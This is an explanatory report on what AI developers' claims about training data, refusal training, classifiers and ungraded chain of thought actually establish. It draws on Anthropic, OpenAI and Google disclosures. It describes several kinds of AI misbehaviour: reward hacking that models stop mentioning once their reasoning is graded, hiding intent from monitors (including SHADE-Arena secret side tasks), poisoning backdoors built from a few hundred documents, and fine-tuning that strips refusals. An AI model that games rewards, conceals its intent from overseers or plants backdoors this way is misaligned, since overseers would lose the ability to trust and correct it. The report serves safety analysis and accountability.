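Researchers at Anthropic ran into this problem when they tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). They had no labelled documents, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write harmful and harmless ones and tested several classifiers on them. They compared the classifiers by F1 score, which combines the share of harmful documents a classifier catches with the share of its flags that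 are correct. A perfect classifier scores 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, scored 0.96, and a much smaller model fine-tuned for the task scored 0.94.

The larger model was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so Chen and colleagues tried using it to recheck documents the small one had picked out. A language model trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on the test of harmful knowledge than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect this happened because real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. A developer could correctly advertise a filter with an F1 score of 0.96 and still tell users very little about what remained in the training data.

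*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason not to dismiss 10,000 documents in a billion as too few to matter. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute among others, trained models from scratch with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed in poisoned documents, each with an ordinary opening, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They wanted to create a backdoor that would make a model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase but write normally otherwise.

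The attack worked on every model size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. These documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents. The number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the data, so a developer cannot show that unwanted data left in the training set is harmless by pointing out that it makes up a tiny percentage.

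The result does not mean that any 250 leftover documents will teach a model something dangerous. Souly and colleagues designed every poisoned document to teach the same lesson about a rare phrase, and nothing in the clean data contradicted it. Documents that a filter misses by accident cover many topics and mostly do not reinforce one another. Further training on clean data also gradually weakened a similar backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The finding is most relevant to data that an attacker may have written, where a few missed documents could be enough to create a backdoor.

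### How excluded material comes back

A developer that has deleted a document may still train on its contents, because other websites may have copied it, translated it or quoted its most important paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, could produce some basic French even though its English training documents contained only occasional snippets of the language. A filter that judges whole documents must either keep a page with one unwanted paragraph or discard the entire page. Their method filters individual tokens instead, and it removed as much medical knowledge from a model as document filtering did, with less damage to its knowledge of general biology.

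Excluded data also returns through suppliers. A developer may remove a website from its own crawl and then buy a dataset that includes it, and neither company will notice unless the vendor kept records of where the text came from. Text written by other models is even harder to trace. A model trained on an excluded textbook can produce a good summary of it, and a filter that searches for the textbook's sentences will miss the summary. Developers who train on such text need to know what the other model was trained on, but they often have no way to find out.

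Benchmark questions, which developers use to measure a model's abilities, are particularly likely to end up back in training data because people discuss and repost them. This overlap between training data and tests, called contamination, can inflate a model's scores. In its card for Claude Opus 4.5, published in November 2025, Anthropic described searching its training data for exact copies, near copies and canary strings, which are markers that benchmark authors insert to help developers find their questions. It still gave readers a useful warning that contamination may have inflated the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition.

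*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compared that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data but still revealed more about contamination than the other two companies. A developer can search its training data for test questions and count the matches, though it may miss some paraphrases. It can therefore say, "We removed all exact and near copies of the test questions that we found." It can safely say, "The model has never seen these questions," only about questions that were kept private and written after the training data was final.

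### From missing data to missing knowledge

Users mostly care whether data was left out because they expect that to change the model. Chen and colleagues tested this by training pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on the same number of unfiltered examples. They then gave both a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge, where guessing scores 25%. The unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%, with no significant loss in other subjects. They report this as a 33% reduction because the unfiltered model beat guessing by 8.7 points and filtering removed 2.9 of those points.

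So the filtered model kept about two-thirds of the measured advantage. A developer could fairly say "We filtered weapons information out of pretraining and this reduced what the model knows", but not "the model has no knowledge of weapons". Because the unfiltered model was only a little better than a guesser, the experiment gives little indication of how well the method would work on a model that knew a lot.

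O'Brien and colleagues had more success with their strict filter. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, one on unfiltered data and the rest on filtered data. They measured dangerous knowledge with biology questions that are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer would score 46% on the original test, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. It also ran a version that does not show the model the choices. On that harder version, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. The filter had no measurable effect on unrelated knowledge.

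The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models, or training them further, on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had excluded. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, while earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, typically fail within a few hundred. One of those safeguards failed quickly even when the team fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles. This is good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, because a model in which it was only suppressed should have recovered it much sooner.

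Rathi and Radford tested whether filtering still works as models grow. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, a model trained without the medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computing power. Removing whole documents instead was equivalent to only about 30 times less computing power. Both figures rose with model size. On two medical exams, the largest filtered models scored near chance.

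These results are encouraging, but the models were tiny by current standards. A larger model may be able to infer an excluded fact from the chemistry and biology left in its training data. A 30-fold reduction in effective computing power also leaves considerable ability, since a model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power of today's best would still answer many medical questions correctly. A developer that wants to claim its own model lacks some knowledge should therefore test that model rather than rely on results from smaller ones.

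Other people can also undo an exclusion if they have the model's weights. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), other researchers later fine-tuned Evo 2 on those genomes and improved some of its dual-use capabilities, meaning those with both beneficial and harmful uses. The developers' claim remained true of the original model but not of the fine-tuned version.

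A model can use facts that were left out of its training data if a user puts them in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used Claude to help write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Models trained on filtered data answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A safeguard added in post-training made the models worse at using such text, but no combination of defences worked once the team both fine-tuned a model and gave it the abstract. Many chatbots can now search the web for missing facts, so "we left this out of the training data" is a poor guide to what the product can tell someone.

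O'Brien and colleagues raise the objection that a person who finds a dangerous paper through a chatbot could have found it with an ordinary search engine. This objection is fair for simple facts but weaker for difficult material, because a capable model can explain a paper and help the reader apply it. Developers could also put this ability to beneficial use by keeping dual-use knowledge out of the weights and giving trusted users a database of it for the model to consult.

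Filtering seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss other experiments in which removing toxic text from the training data sometimes made models easier to trick into harmful answers. They suggest that detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, so a filter can remove it, while a tendency such as rudeness does not depend on precise knowledge. A model may also need some familiarity with abuse to recognise and decline it. Rathi and Radford did not find this problem with medical knowledge, and their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did. If O'Brien and colleagues' explanation is right, users can infer much less about a model's manners from "we removed hateful text" than about its knowledge of virology from "we removed virology papers".

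### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A model can pick up a behaviour from training data that never mentions it. Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In their experiments, as summarised in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with an animal such as cats, and then had it continue lists of numbers. They fine-tuned a second model, the student, on only these numbers, so filtering out mentions of the animal would have removed nothing. The student sometimes came to favour the same animal. In the best-known case, GPT-4.1 nano named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

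Ordinary prose can carry a preference too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), a teacher model with a preference for an animal paraphrased unrelated text, and the researchers strictly filtered out paraphrases that changed the meaning. Training a student model on the rest raised its preference for the animal by up to 19 percentage points. The preference rose even when the text contradicted it. A developer may still be able to find such a trait without access to the training data, using a method from *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) that identifies it from the changes fine-tuning made to the student.

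The conditions for the effect are less clear. Cloud and colleagues found the effect when the teacher and student started from the same model, but not when they started from different ones. They also gave a mathematical argument that a shared starting point helps. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found no transfer of three animal preferences from an OLMo model to a Qwen model. For example, the student named dogs 5.2% of the time after training, down from 10.1% before.

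In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of trials on smaller models and did find transfer between different models, though it was much weaker. They counted a trial only if the student preferred the animal more than every control student did. When teacher and student were copies of the same Pythia model, 97% of trials passed, with a median increase among those of 35 percentage points. Between the Pythia and OLMo families, 14% passed, with a median increase of 2.5 points. They also observed transfer when they adjusted all of a student's weights, which is evidence against the effect being an artefact of LoRA, a method that uses less compute by training only a small set of added weights.

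Tang and colleagues also investigated how numbers could carry a preference. They replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers with the same frequencies but no meaningful order. These still produced 40–92% of the original effect in Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo models, so the order of the numbers must have mattered more in OLMo.

Most of this work concerns harmless preferences in models fine-tuned on very narrow data. It does not show that a model can learn the recipe for a toxin from a list of numbers. But in the 2025 experiments, models also passed on some harmful behaviour, and developers routinely train new models on text written by older ones. A developer can honestly say that it removed every document that mentioned a trait and still be wrong to conclude that the new model lacks it. Users would be better informed if the developer also disclosed which models wrote the training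 text and whether those models had the trait.

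## Claims that a model was trained to refuse

A developer that talks about refusals may be making any of four claims, and users easily confuse them. For requests to help make a biological weapon, the claims are:

| Claim | What it concerns | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| "We trained the model to refuse these requests." | What the developer did | The training examples, the grading rules, and a record that the run used them |
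| "The model refused 98% of these requests in our tests." | What one version did in one set of tests | The test prompts, the answers and the method of grading |
| "The model will refuse these requests." | Every future conversation | Nothing a developer has, though tests can make refusal likely |
| "Our product blocks these requests." | The software around the model | The settings and logs of the blocking software |

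A developer might say that a model was trained to refuse a request, that the model refuses it, or that the product blocks it. Each of these claims can be true while the others are false. A model can go through refusal training and still answer, and a product can block a request that its model would have answered.

### From written rules to rewards

Refusal training starts with a written policy on which requests the model should decline. The policy has to separate requests that look alike. For example, in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic says the models should answer a question about how to store ammunition at home but not one about the best ways to injure protesters.

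The developer then needs example conversations that apply the policy, written by people or models. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022 and used for Claude Opus 4, a model drafts an answer, criticises it against a written principle and rewrites it. The developer trains the model on the rewritten answers until a refusal becomes the likely response to a harmful request.

In the reinforcement learning that follows, the grader has to penalise needless refusals as well as harmful answers, or the model would learn to refuse everything. Suppose that a useful answer earns 1 point, a harmful one costs 9 and a refusal earns 0. If there is a probability p that the person asking means harm, the expected reward for answering is:

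(1 − p) × 1 − p × 9 = 1 − 10p

Answering earns a higher expected score than refusing only if p, the chance that the request is harmful, is below 10%, so the model learns to refuse a kind of request that is harmless 88% of the time. If the developer cut the penalty for answering a harmful request from 9 points to 4, the model would answer until p reached 20%. Real graders are more complicated, but every developer has to balance refusing harmless requests against answering harmful ones, and users can't learn where that balance was set from the statement "we trained the model to refuse harmful requests."

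Training a model to refuse produces a tendency in its weights, not a list of rules that it must consult. Some developers also give the model rules to read while it works. OpenAI used to train its computer-operating models to follow one fixed policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. It instead trained GPT-5.4 Thinking to follow whatever confirmation policy appears in its instructions, so that OpenAI can update the policy quickly and businesses can adjust parts of it. The claim "We trained the model to ask before risky actions" is still true, but what the model asks about now depends partly on instructions that OpenAI and businesses can change.

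### Classifiers around the model

A product can also block requests with a classifier, a separate program that scores the request or the answer and stops it if the score is above some threshold. Training the classifier does not change the main model. The developer can improve the classifier overnight, run it on only some customers' traffic, or switch it off.

In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 without classifiers gave a harmless response to 98.43% of clearly harmful requests. Anthropic then reran the biology prompts with its new safeguards, which blocked every harmful answer. The overall figure rose only to 98.76%, because the model's other failures were on topics that these safeguards did not cover. Anthropic could fairly summarize that test by saying that its product blocks harmful biology requests, but not that it blocks harmful requests in general.

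Anthropic said in the same card that its core safety commitments, which cover the most serious risks, relied primarily on layers of protection outside the model. It acknowledged that people could get around the model's refusals with effort. To judge how well a company guards against biological weapons, a reader therefore needs to know about its classifiers at least as much as about its training.

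### What a specification tells users

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe the behaviour each company wants. They are evidence about training only if the company also explains how it used the text. When Anthropic published the current form of its constitution in January 2026, it said it used the document at several stages of training, and that Claude used it to write example conversations and rank possible answers. Someone with access to the training data could check this process claim.

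Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for training that departs from its constitution. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on one of the company's safety reports, quotes this plan and describes progress on it and related plans as marginal. Until such a check is working, the statement "we train our models according to our constitution" is better understood as an aim than as a verified fact.

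In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. It retired much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. This may well lead to better behaviour, but it gives users fewer specific predictions to test, because people can argue at length about whether a particular refusal showed good judgement. The firm limits that OpenAI kept are easier to check, since one bad answer is enough to show that a model breaks them.

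A specification still helps a user whose request the model has wrongly refused. She can point to the passage the model failed to follow, and the company cannot easily reply that it wanted the refusal.

### What refusal rates measure

Anthropic has replaced Claude Opus 4 with newer models, so its May 2025 scores are historical, but its system card shows how much a refusal rate depends on the test. Its 98.43% score comes from tens of thousands of single messages in several languages, all simple and clearly against the rules. An automatic grader judged the answers. On harmless questions about sensitive subjects, the model refused 0.07% of the time, compared with 0.45% for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

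These are excellent scores on easy cases. Anthropic used human raters for requests whose purpose was unclear, and reported no rate. It said only that its new models were about as harmless as the previous one and more often gave general information instead of refusing. Conversations that were long or that users presented as research or education sometimes led to answers that were not clearly harmless. The model also did worse when it had tools for writing and running code. It averaged 88% on three sets of harmful and borderline coding tasks before Anthropic added further safeguards, though needless refusals also count against that average.

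OpenAI runs two kinds of test for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and their results are not comparable. One uses difficult conversations in which OpenAI's existing models had not yet responded ideally, and OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average use. The other replays real conversations, and 99.9534% of its outputs had no harassment violation, which leaves about one violation in 2,150 outputs.

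The 99.9534% is OpenAI's estimate of the share of all outputs that contain no harassment, and most people in the sample were not asking for anything harmful. If only one conversation in 10,000 contained a request for harassment, a model that granted every such request would still score about 99.99%. The estimate therefore doesn't show whether the model refuses these requests, which would require the share of harmful requests it refused. It does indicate how often the product generates harassment, though OpenAI expects its other safeguards to make the actual rate of harassment lower.

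More recent models have also failed outside ordinary chat. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), Anthropic found with new tests that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more open to harmful misuse in some settings where they operated a computer, and that they sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons. Anthropic had certainly trained earlier models to refuse such help in conversation, and there is no reason to think it stopped. More likely, the training did not carry over fully to a task made of many small steps, none of which looks much like a dangerous question.

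### How easily refusals come undone

Early research found that refusal training often changed a model only superficially. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples removed much of its tendency to refuse. Harmless training data also weakened refusals, though less. OpenAI has since retired that generation of models, so the exact number of examples is of historical interest. But the problem persisted in 2025, when O'Brien and colleagues undid one safeguard with Wikipedia articles.

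*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, a 2024 paper by Qi, Panda and colleagues, reports that refusal training mostly changed the first few tokens of an answer in the models studied. A model that began with an apology went on to refuse, but if something got it past the opening words without refusing, it tended to continue much as it would have without the training. This fits Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4 was easier to mislead when a user could write the beginning of its answer.

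Refusals can also persist after a developer tries to remove them. Anthropic makes "helpful-only" versions of its models, without the training to avoid harm, so that refusals do not hide dangerous abilities during tests. In one test on influenza, about 2% of the written reasoning from the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4 still included plans to withhold details. So it would be too strong to say that refusals are shallow in general, but no developer can assume that they will survive later training.

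This matters most to people who use a model that another company has adapted. If a hospital's supplier fine-tunes an open model on medical notes, the original developer can still truthfully say that it trained the model to refuse, but the developer's refusal rates no longer apply to the hospital's version. The supplier needs to repeat the tests and publish its own results.

### A safety dataset left out by mistake

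In testing, Anthropic found that early versions of Claude Opus 4 would follow harmful instructions in a system prompt, the text a business uses to tell a model how to behave in its product. In simulations, the models bought stolen identities and gave advice on attacking infrastructure. When told to work for a medical advice app that sold sham treatments, they complied in almost every case.

Anthropic reports that staff investigating the problem found they had mistakenly omitted the only fine-tuning dataset that included harmful system prompts. Anthropic did not think this was the only cause. It restored the dataset and also had to make several other kinds of changes to its training. In its tests, the released model very rarely followed harmful system prompts, and usually only when someone had also written large parts of its answers for it.

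Before the discovery, Anthropic could probably have said truthfully that it had trained these versions to refuse harmful requests, since only one kind of example was missing. "We trained them to refuse harmful instructions in system prompts" would have been false, even if staff sincerely believed it. They knew what data they had planned to include, which is poor evidence of what the training run actually included. The honest statement at that point was, "We intended to train the model on harmful system prompts, but the current version often obeys them." Anthropic could have said the second half without knowing that data was missing, because tests had already shown the problem.

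After the discovery, an honest statement would have been: "We trained earlier versions without this dataset by mistake. We have restored it and made other changes, and in our tests the released version very rarely follows such instructions." Anthropic published an account close to this in the card that accompanied the model, so users did not have to wait for a correction.

The omission also affected what Anthropic could say about outside testing. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 that still had the fault and advised against deploying it. Anthropic thought the fault explained most but not all of what Apollo had found. It believed the final model behaved much like its other models, but it had no Apollo test results for that version. Anthropic disclosed which version Apollo had tested, and it would have been misleading to say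 only that Apollo tested Claude Opus 4.

A file list would have revealed the missing dataset, but not a later error. According to thezvi, Anthropic trained Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on a dataset meant to teach the model to report its own bad behaviour. The conversations included both the bad behaviour and the report, and the model was supposed to learn only from the report. A bug gave every assistant turn full weight, so the model also learned to misbehave. It became roughly twice as likely as Claude Mythos Preview had been at a similar stage to continue a harmful answer that someone else had begun.

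Anthropic noticed the error, fixed it and restarted training from a point before it had added the dataset. Until then, the statement "we trained the model on examples of honest self-reporting" would have been true but quite misleading. To know that a model received safety training, a developer has to check both that the data was included and how the training program used it.

### The contractor chats that no filter checked

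For eleven months, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with models and rate their answers. The company disclosed this gap in August 2026 in its *Risk Report* (2026). According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic first released models with these classifiers in May 2025, and the gap lasted until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

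The cause was a setting intended for internal use, which stopped the classifiers on these platforms from blocking anything or recording what they would have flagged. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even a less capable attacker. Switching off a classifier does not change a model's weights, so any refusal training these models had still applied. But Anthropic had added the classifiers because it did not want to depend on that training alone.

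Before April 2026, Anthropic could truthfully have said that it released its models with classifiers against biological weapons, but not that the classifiers checked all use of the models. Its own monitoring would not have shown that the second claim was false, because unrecorded traffic and harmless traffic both produce no alerts. To have adequate grounds for that claim, Anthropic needed to list every route to its models and send a test request through each one. Without such a check, the honest statement would have been, "Our classifiers cover our public products. We have not confirmed that they cover every route used by staff and contractors."

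Anthropic uses similarly limited wording in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, where it says its "generally released models" come with safeguards, including classifiers that run over Claude's inputs. That statement would have been accurate throughout the eleven months. Customers can rely on it for the product they use, but it does not address what contractors can do.

The gap also undermined an assurance that Anthropic had already published. Its first *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk as very low while the classifiers were still off. Anthropic now says that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface" at the time, and has raised its rating for February to low. The original rating was presumably sincere, and six months was not a long time to take to correct it, given that Anthropic found the gap only in April.

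After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had typed on these platforms during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the remaining 440 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk.

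The review is reassuring about ordinary contractors but less so about red-teamers. Anthropic says that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. The attacker's requests would have looked like part of the job. If the 30 transcripts came from the 378 flagged in red-teaming exercises, there could still be, at 95% confidence, as many as about 34 bad ones among the 378 even though the review found none in the 30. Reading the other 348 would have been little work compared with screening 133 million exchanges.

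After the review, an honest statement would have been: "For eleven months, our biological-weapons classifiers did not run on about 133 million contractor exchanges. We used a model to search those exchanges, read some of the ones it flagged and found no clear misuse." It should also have included Anthropic's warning that the discovery makes it more likely that similar gaps exist. thezvi considers such gaps the right thing to worry about, and suspects that someone who claimed to have bypassed the classifiers might well have used a route where they were not running, rather than a clever prompt.

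## Claims about what training did not reward or punish

Developers also make claims about what they did not grade during training. Reinforcement learning favours whatever the graders score highly, so users have reason to ask what the graders looked at. The claim that has caused developers the most trouble is that they graded the model's answers and actions but not its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering or acting.

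### Why developers leave the reasoning ungraded

A model's reasoning often shows a plan that is hidden in its finished work. OpenAI gave a coding agent partly written programs and told it to make all the tests pass. An automated monitor that read both the agent's reasoning and its actions was very good at flagging attempts to subvert the tests.

Grading an agent's reasoning can make that reasoning useless for detecting cheating. Suppose an agent cheats by writing in the answer a test expects instead of fixing the program, and a grader who sees only the finished code notices half the time. The agent then gets the same average reward whether or not its reasoning mentions the cheat. If the grader also reads the reasoning, they catch every cheat the agent mentions but still miss half of the others. Training now favours leaving the cheat out of the reasoning over mentioning it, and the agent may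 learn to do that more easily than it learns to fix the program.

In a passage that thezvi quotes in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, OpenAI reports that training a model not to think about cheating may improve its performance in the short run, but some of the misbehaviour remains and the model can learn to hide its intent. OpenAI therefore advises other developers against putting strong pressure of this kind on the reasoning of the most capable models.

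In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes there. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures for reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a high score but defeat the purpose of the task. The model did not mention about 11.2% of its reward hacks at the beginning of training and about 36.4% by the end. Terms related to hacking became 61% rarer, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common.

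Anyone who watched only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the model was cheating more. If those features track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, there were 126 by the end, and the number of silent hacks rose from about 11 to about 46.

Google already had this run, which was small and not part of any production model, and later used it to estimate the effect of training on the reasoning. It also did a comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning, and the model mentioned hacks about equally often throughout. The comparison is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about hacks. Two runs can't show how strong the effect would be in a much larger model, or with a grader that gave less weight to the reasoning.

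### A promise about every grader

A developer can truthfully say "we did not grade the reasoning" only if it kept the reasoning from every grader in every training environment. An environment consists of a task, the materials the model works on, and the program that scores the work. The task might be to book a flight on a simulated website or correct a spreadsheet. The record of each attempt, called an episode, contains both the reasoning and the answer, so the developer has to remove the reasoning before sending the rest to a grader. If that step fails in even one environment, the claim is false for the whole model.

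If a developer has 1,000 environments, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of exposing the reasoning by mistake, the chance that none of them does is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A claim that no environment exposed the reasoning would then probably be false, even if the developer was right to trust each of its teams.

The meaning of "grading" is also unclear. A scoring program that checks only the total at the bottom of a spreadsheet gives the same reward whatever the model's reasoning was, even if the program has access to that reasoning. "No grader could see the reasoning" is therefore a stronger claim than "no reward depended on the reasoning". A developer can also influence the reasoning without rewarding it, for instance by choosing which older transcripts a new model learns to imitate.

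### Anthropic's repeated errors

Anthropic exposed the reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), of several Claude models to its graders. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, describes the history. With Claude Opus 4, the problem seems to have been that Anthropic had not decided whether it wanted to avoid such training. Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later clarified this.

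Anthropic disclosed in Claude Opus 4.6's system card that a technical error had exposed the model's reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. In its April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed a far larger error, which had given scoring code access to the reasoning in about 8% of that model's reinforcement-learning episodes. In some cases the code included graders that imitate people's preferences, and the content of the reasoning could easily have affected their scores. The affected episodes all involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, or a small set of science and mathematics tasks.

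The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it lasted through the training of three models. Anthropic had volunteered an exception in the Opus 4.6 card that affected fewer than one sample in 10,000, and most readers would have assumed it was the only one. Presumably Anthropic thought so too. A developer that lists its known exceptions should also explain how hard it looked for others.

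In the April update, Anthropic words its claim more carefully, saying that it does not train against the chain of thought, apart from two exceptions. The first is the 8% error. The second is that some of the example transcripts used in fine-tuning came from earlier models and were selected by filters that had access to the reasoning. No grader scored the new model's reasoning at that stage, but the filters affected what kind of reasoning it would copy.

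Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but considers it plausible that the model became better at reasoning out of sight or at keeping secrets. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Earlier models had almost never succeeded when they wrote long chains of thought, while Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time. The increase could just reflect a more capable model, and separating the two explanations would require a comparison like Google's, with and without the exposure.

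In another test, which was narrower but more reassuring, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase and found that the model solved them just as well. This suggests that the model was not hiding information in its exact choice of words, but the test can't detect reasoning that the model never wrote down.

Redwood Research praises Anthropic for reporting the errors openly, and points out that Anthropic did not rely much on readable reasoning in its case that the model was safe. It still considers the repetition a bad sign, and thinks Anthropic should have changed its process after the first error so that at least this mistake could not happen again.

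### OpenAI's errors and what its tests could miss

In the same article, Redwood Research applauded OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" where Anthropic had failed. This was a reasonable guess, since OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to describe their own bad intentions. Redwood had also heard that people at OpenAI were working hard to keep the reasoning out of the grading. OpenAI then reported that it had made the same kind of mistake in several recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. A model's apparent candour and its developer's good intentions are not adequate grounds for saying that no grader saw the reasoning.

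OpenAI found the errors by building a system that automatically detects such grading and running it on past training runs. The errors had therefore gone unnoticed while several models were trained. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader was a language model that scored 1.5% of episodes. OpenAI can now also run the detector on new models, which should make similar errors less likely.

OpenAI also investigated whether the grading had done any damage, and shared a draft of its findings with outside reviewers. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes two main pieces of evidence. First, letting the graders see the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the scores they gave. Second, OpenAI's monitorability score, which measures how useful the reasoning is to someone monitoring the model, stayed fairly constant over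 the affected part of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of another affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no change in this score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion that the damage was probably small. The evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about releasing the models, because it ruled out a large and obvious effect. He was also persuaded by experiments in which OpenAI deliberately graded the reasoning. All but one of these affected more samples than the accident had in any released model, and the properties OpenAI examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, did not change substantially.

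His main worry was a rare effect that these tests would miss. Suppose that in 0.1% of the affected episodes the model wrote that it wanted power, and the grader lowered its score only in those episodes. The model could learn to stop mentioning this goal while still having it. The graders' average scores would hardly change. Neither would the monitorability score, because the rest of the reasoning would be as informative as before.

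Such episodes would make up 1.5% × 0.1% of the total, or 15 in a million. Redwood Research gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error. The error weakens its argument that even this small share of training might exceed what researchers used in almost any study of the problem, but doesn't refute it, because OpenAI keeps the scale of its training secret. If the run contained ten trillion tokens, which the reviewer suggests is possible, 15 in a million would still be 150 million tokens.

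OpenAI staff told him that they considered this scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. He also thought it unlikely, and put the chance that the grading had taught the models to suppress such admissions at perhaps 3%. Even if it had, he expected that a model's reasoning would usually still reveal an attempt to do something harmful. But people would lose early evidence that the model had bad goals, and later models trained on its output might also learn to suppress such admissions.

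A weaker and more widespread effect would be hard to detect too. OpenAI compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not, and slightly reworded the graders' instructions to measure how much scores differ anyway. If rewording alone changes 3% of the scores, for example, the comparison can't rule out that the reasoning changes another 1%. The reviewer suggests that OpenAI publish the average change in score caused by seeing the reasoning, divided by how much scores normally vary. Readers could then see roughly how much pressure there had been.

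How convincing OpenAI's overall case is depends on what the reader assumes about facts OpenAI did not disclose. If the reader assumes they would all support OpenAI, the reviewer considers its conclusion very reasonable. If the reader ignores every statement OpenAI makes without sharing the evidence, the case looks somewhat weaker. This approach is closest to how the reviewer reached his own verdict. If the reader assumes OpenAI selected its evidence to reassure people, the reviewer considers the case "absolutely not convincing".

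For most users, the middle assumption seems right. OpenAI published bad news that outsiders would have struggled to discover, and it added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publication. A company trying to bury the problem would be unlikely to do either. But OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the answer, so users have little reason to credit it for evidence that no outsider has seen.

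### How many checks it takes

A developer can look for this kind of error by taking random episodes and reading exactly what the grader received. If a share p of episodes is affected, the chance that n random checks find at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this to errors of the sizes that Anthropic and OpenAI reported:

| Share of episodes affected | Chance that 100 checks find it | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
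|---|---|---|
| 8% (Claude Mythos Preview) | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 78% | 199 |
| 0.01% (upper limit for the earlier error in Opus 4.6) | 1% | about 30,000 |

One person could have found the 8% error in an afternoon. Redwood Research similarly guesses that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 would have taken a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for catching faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks, though it calls these estimates wild speculation. The estimates also depend on the checker knowing that graders should not see the reasoning, because someone who didn't know this could read all 100 records and notice nothing wrong.

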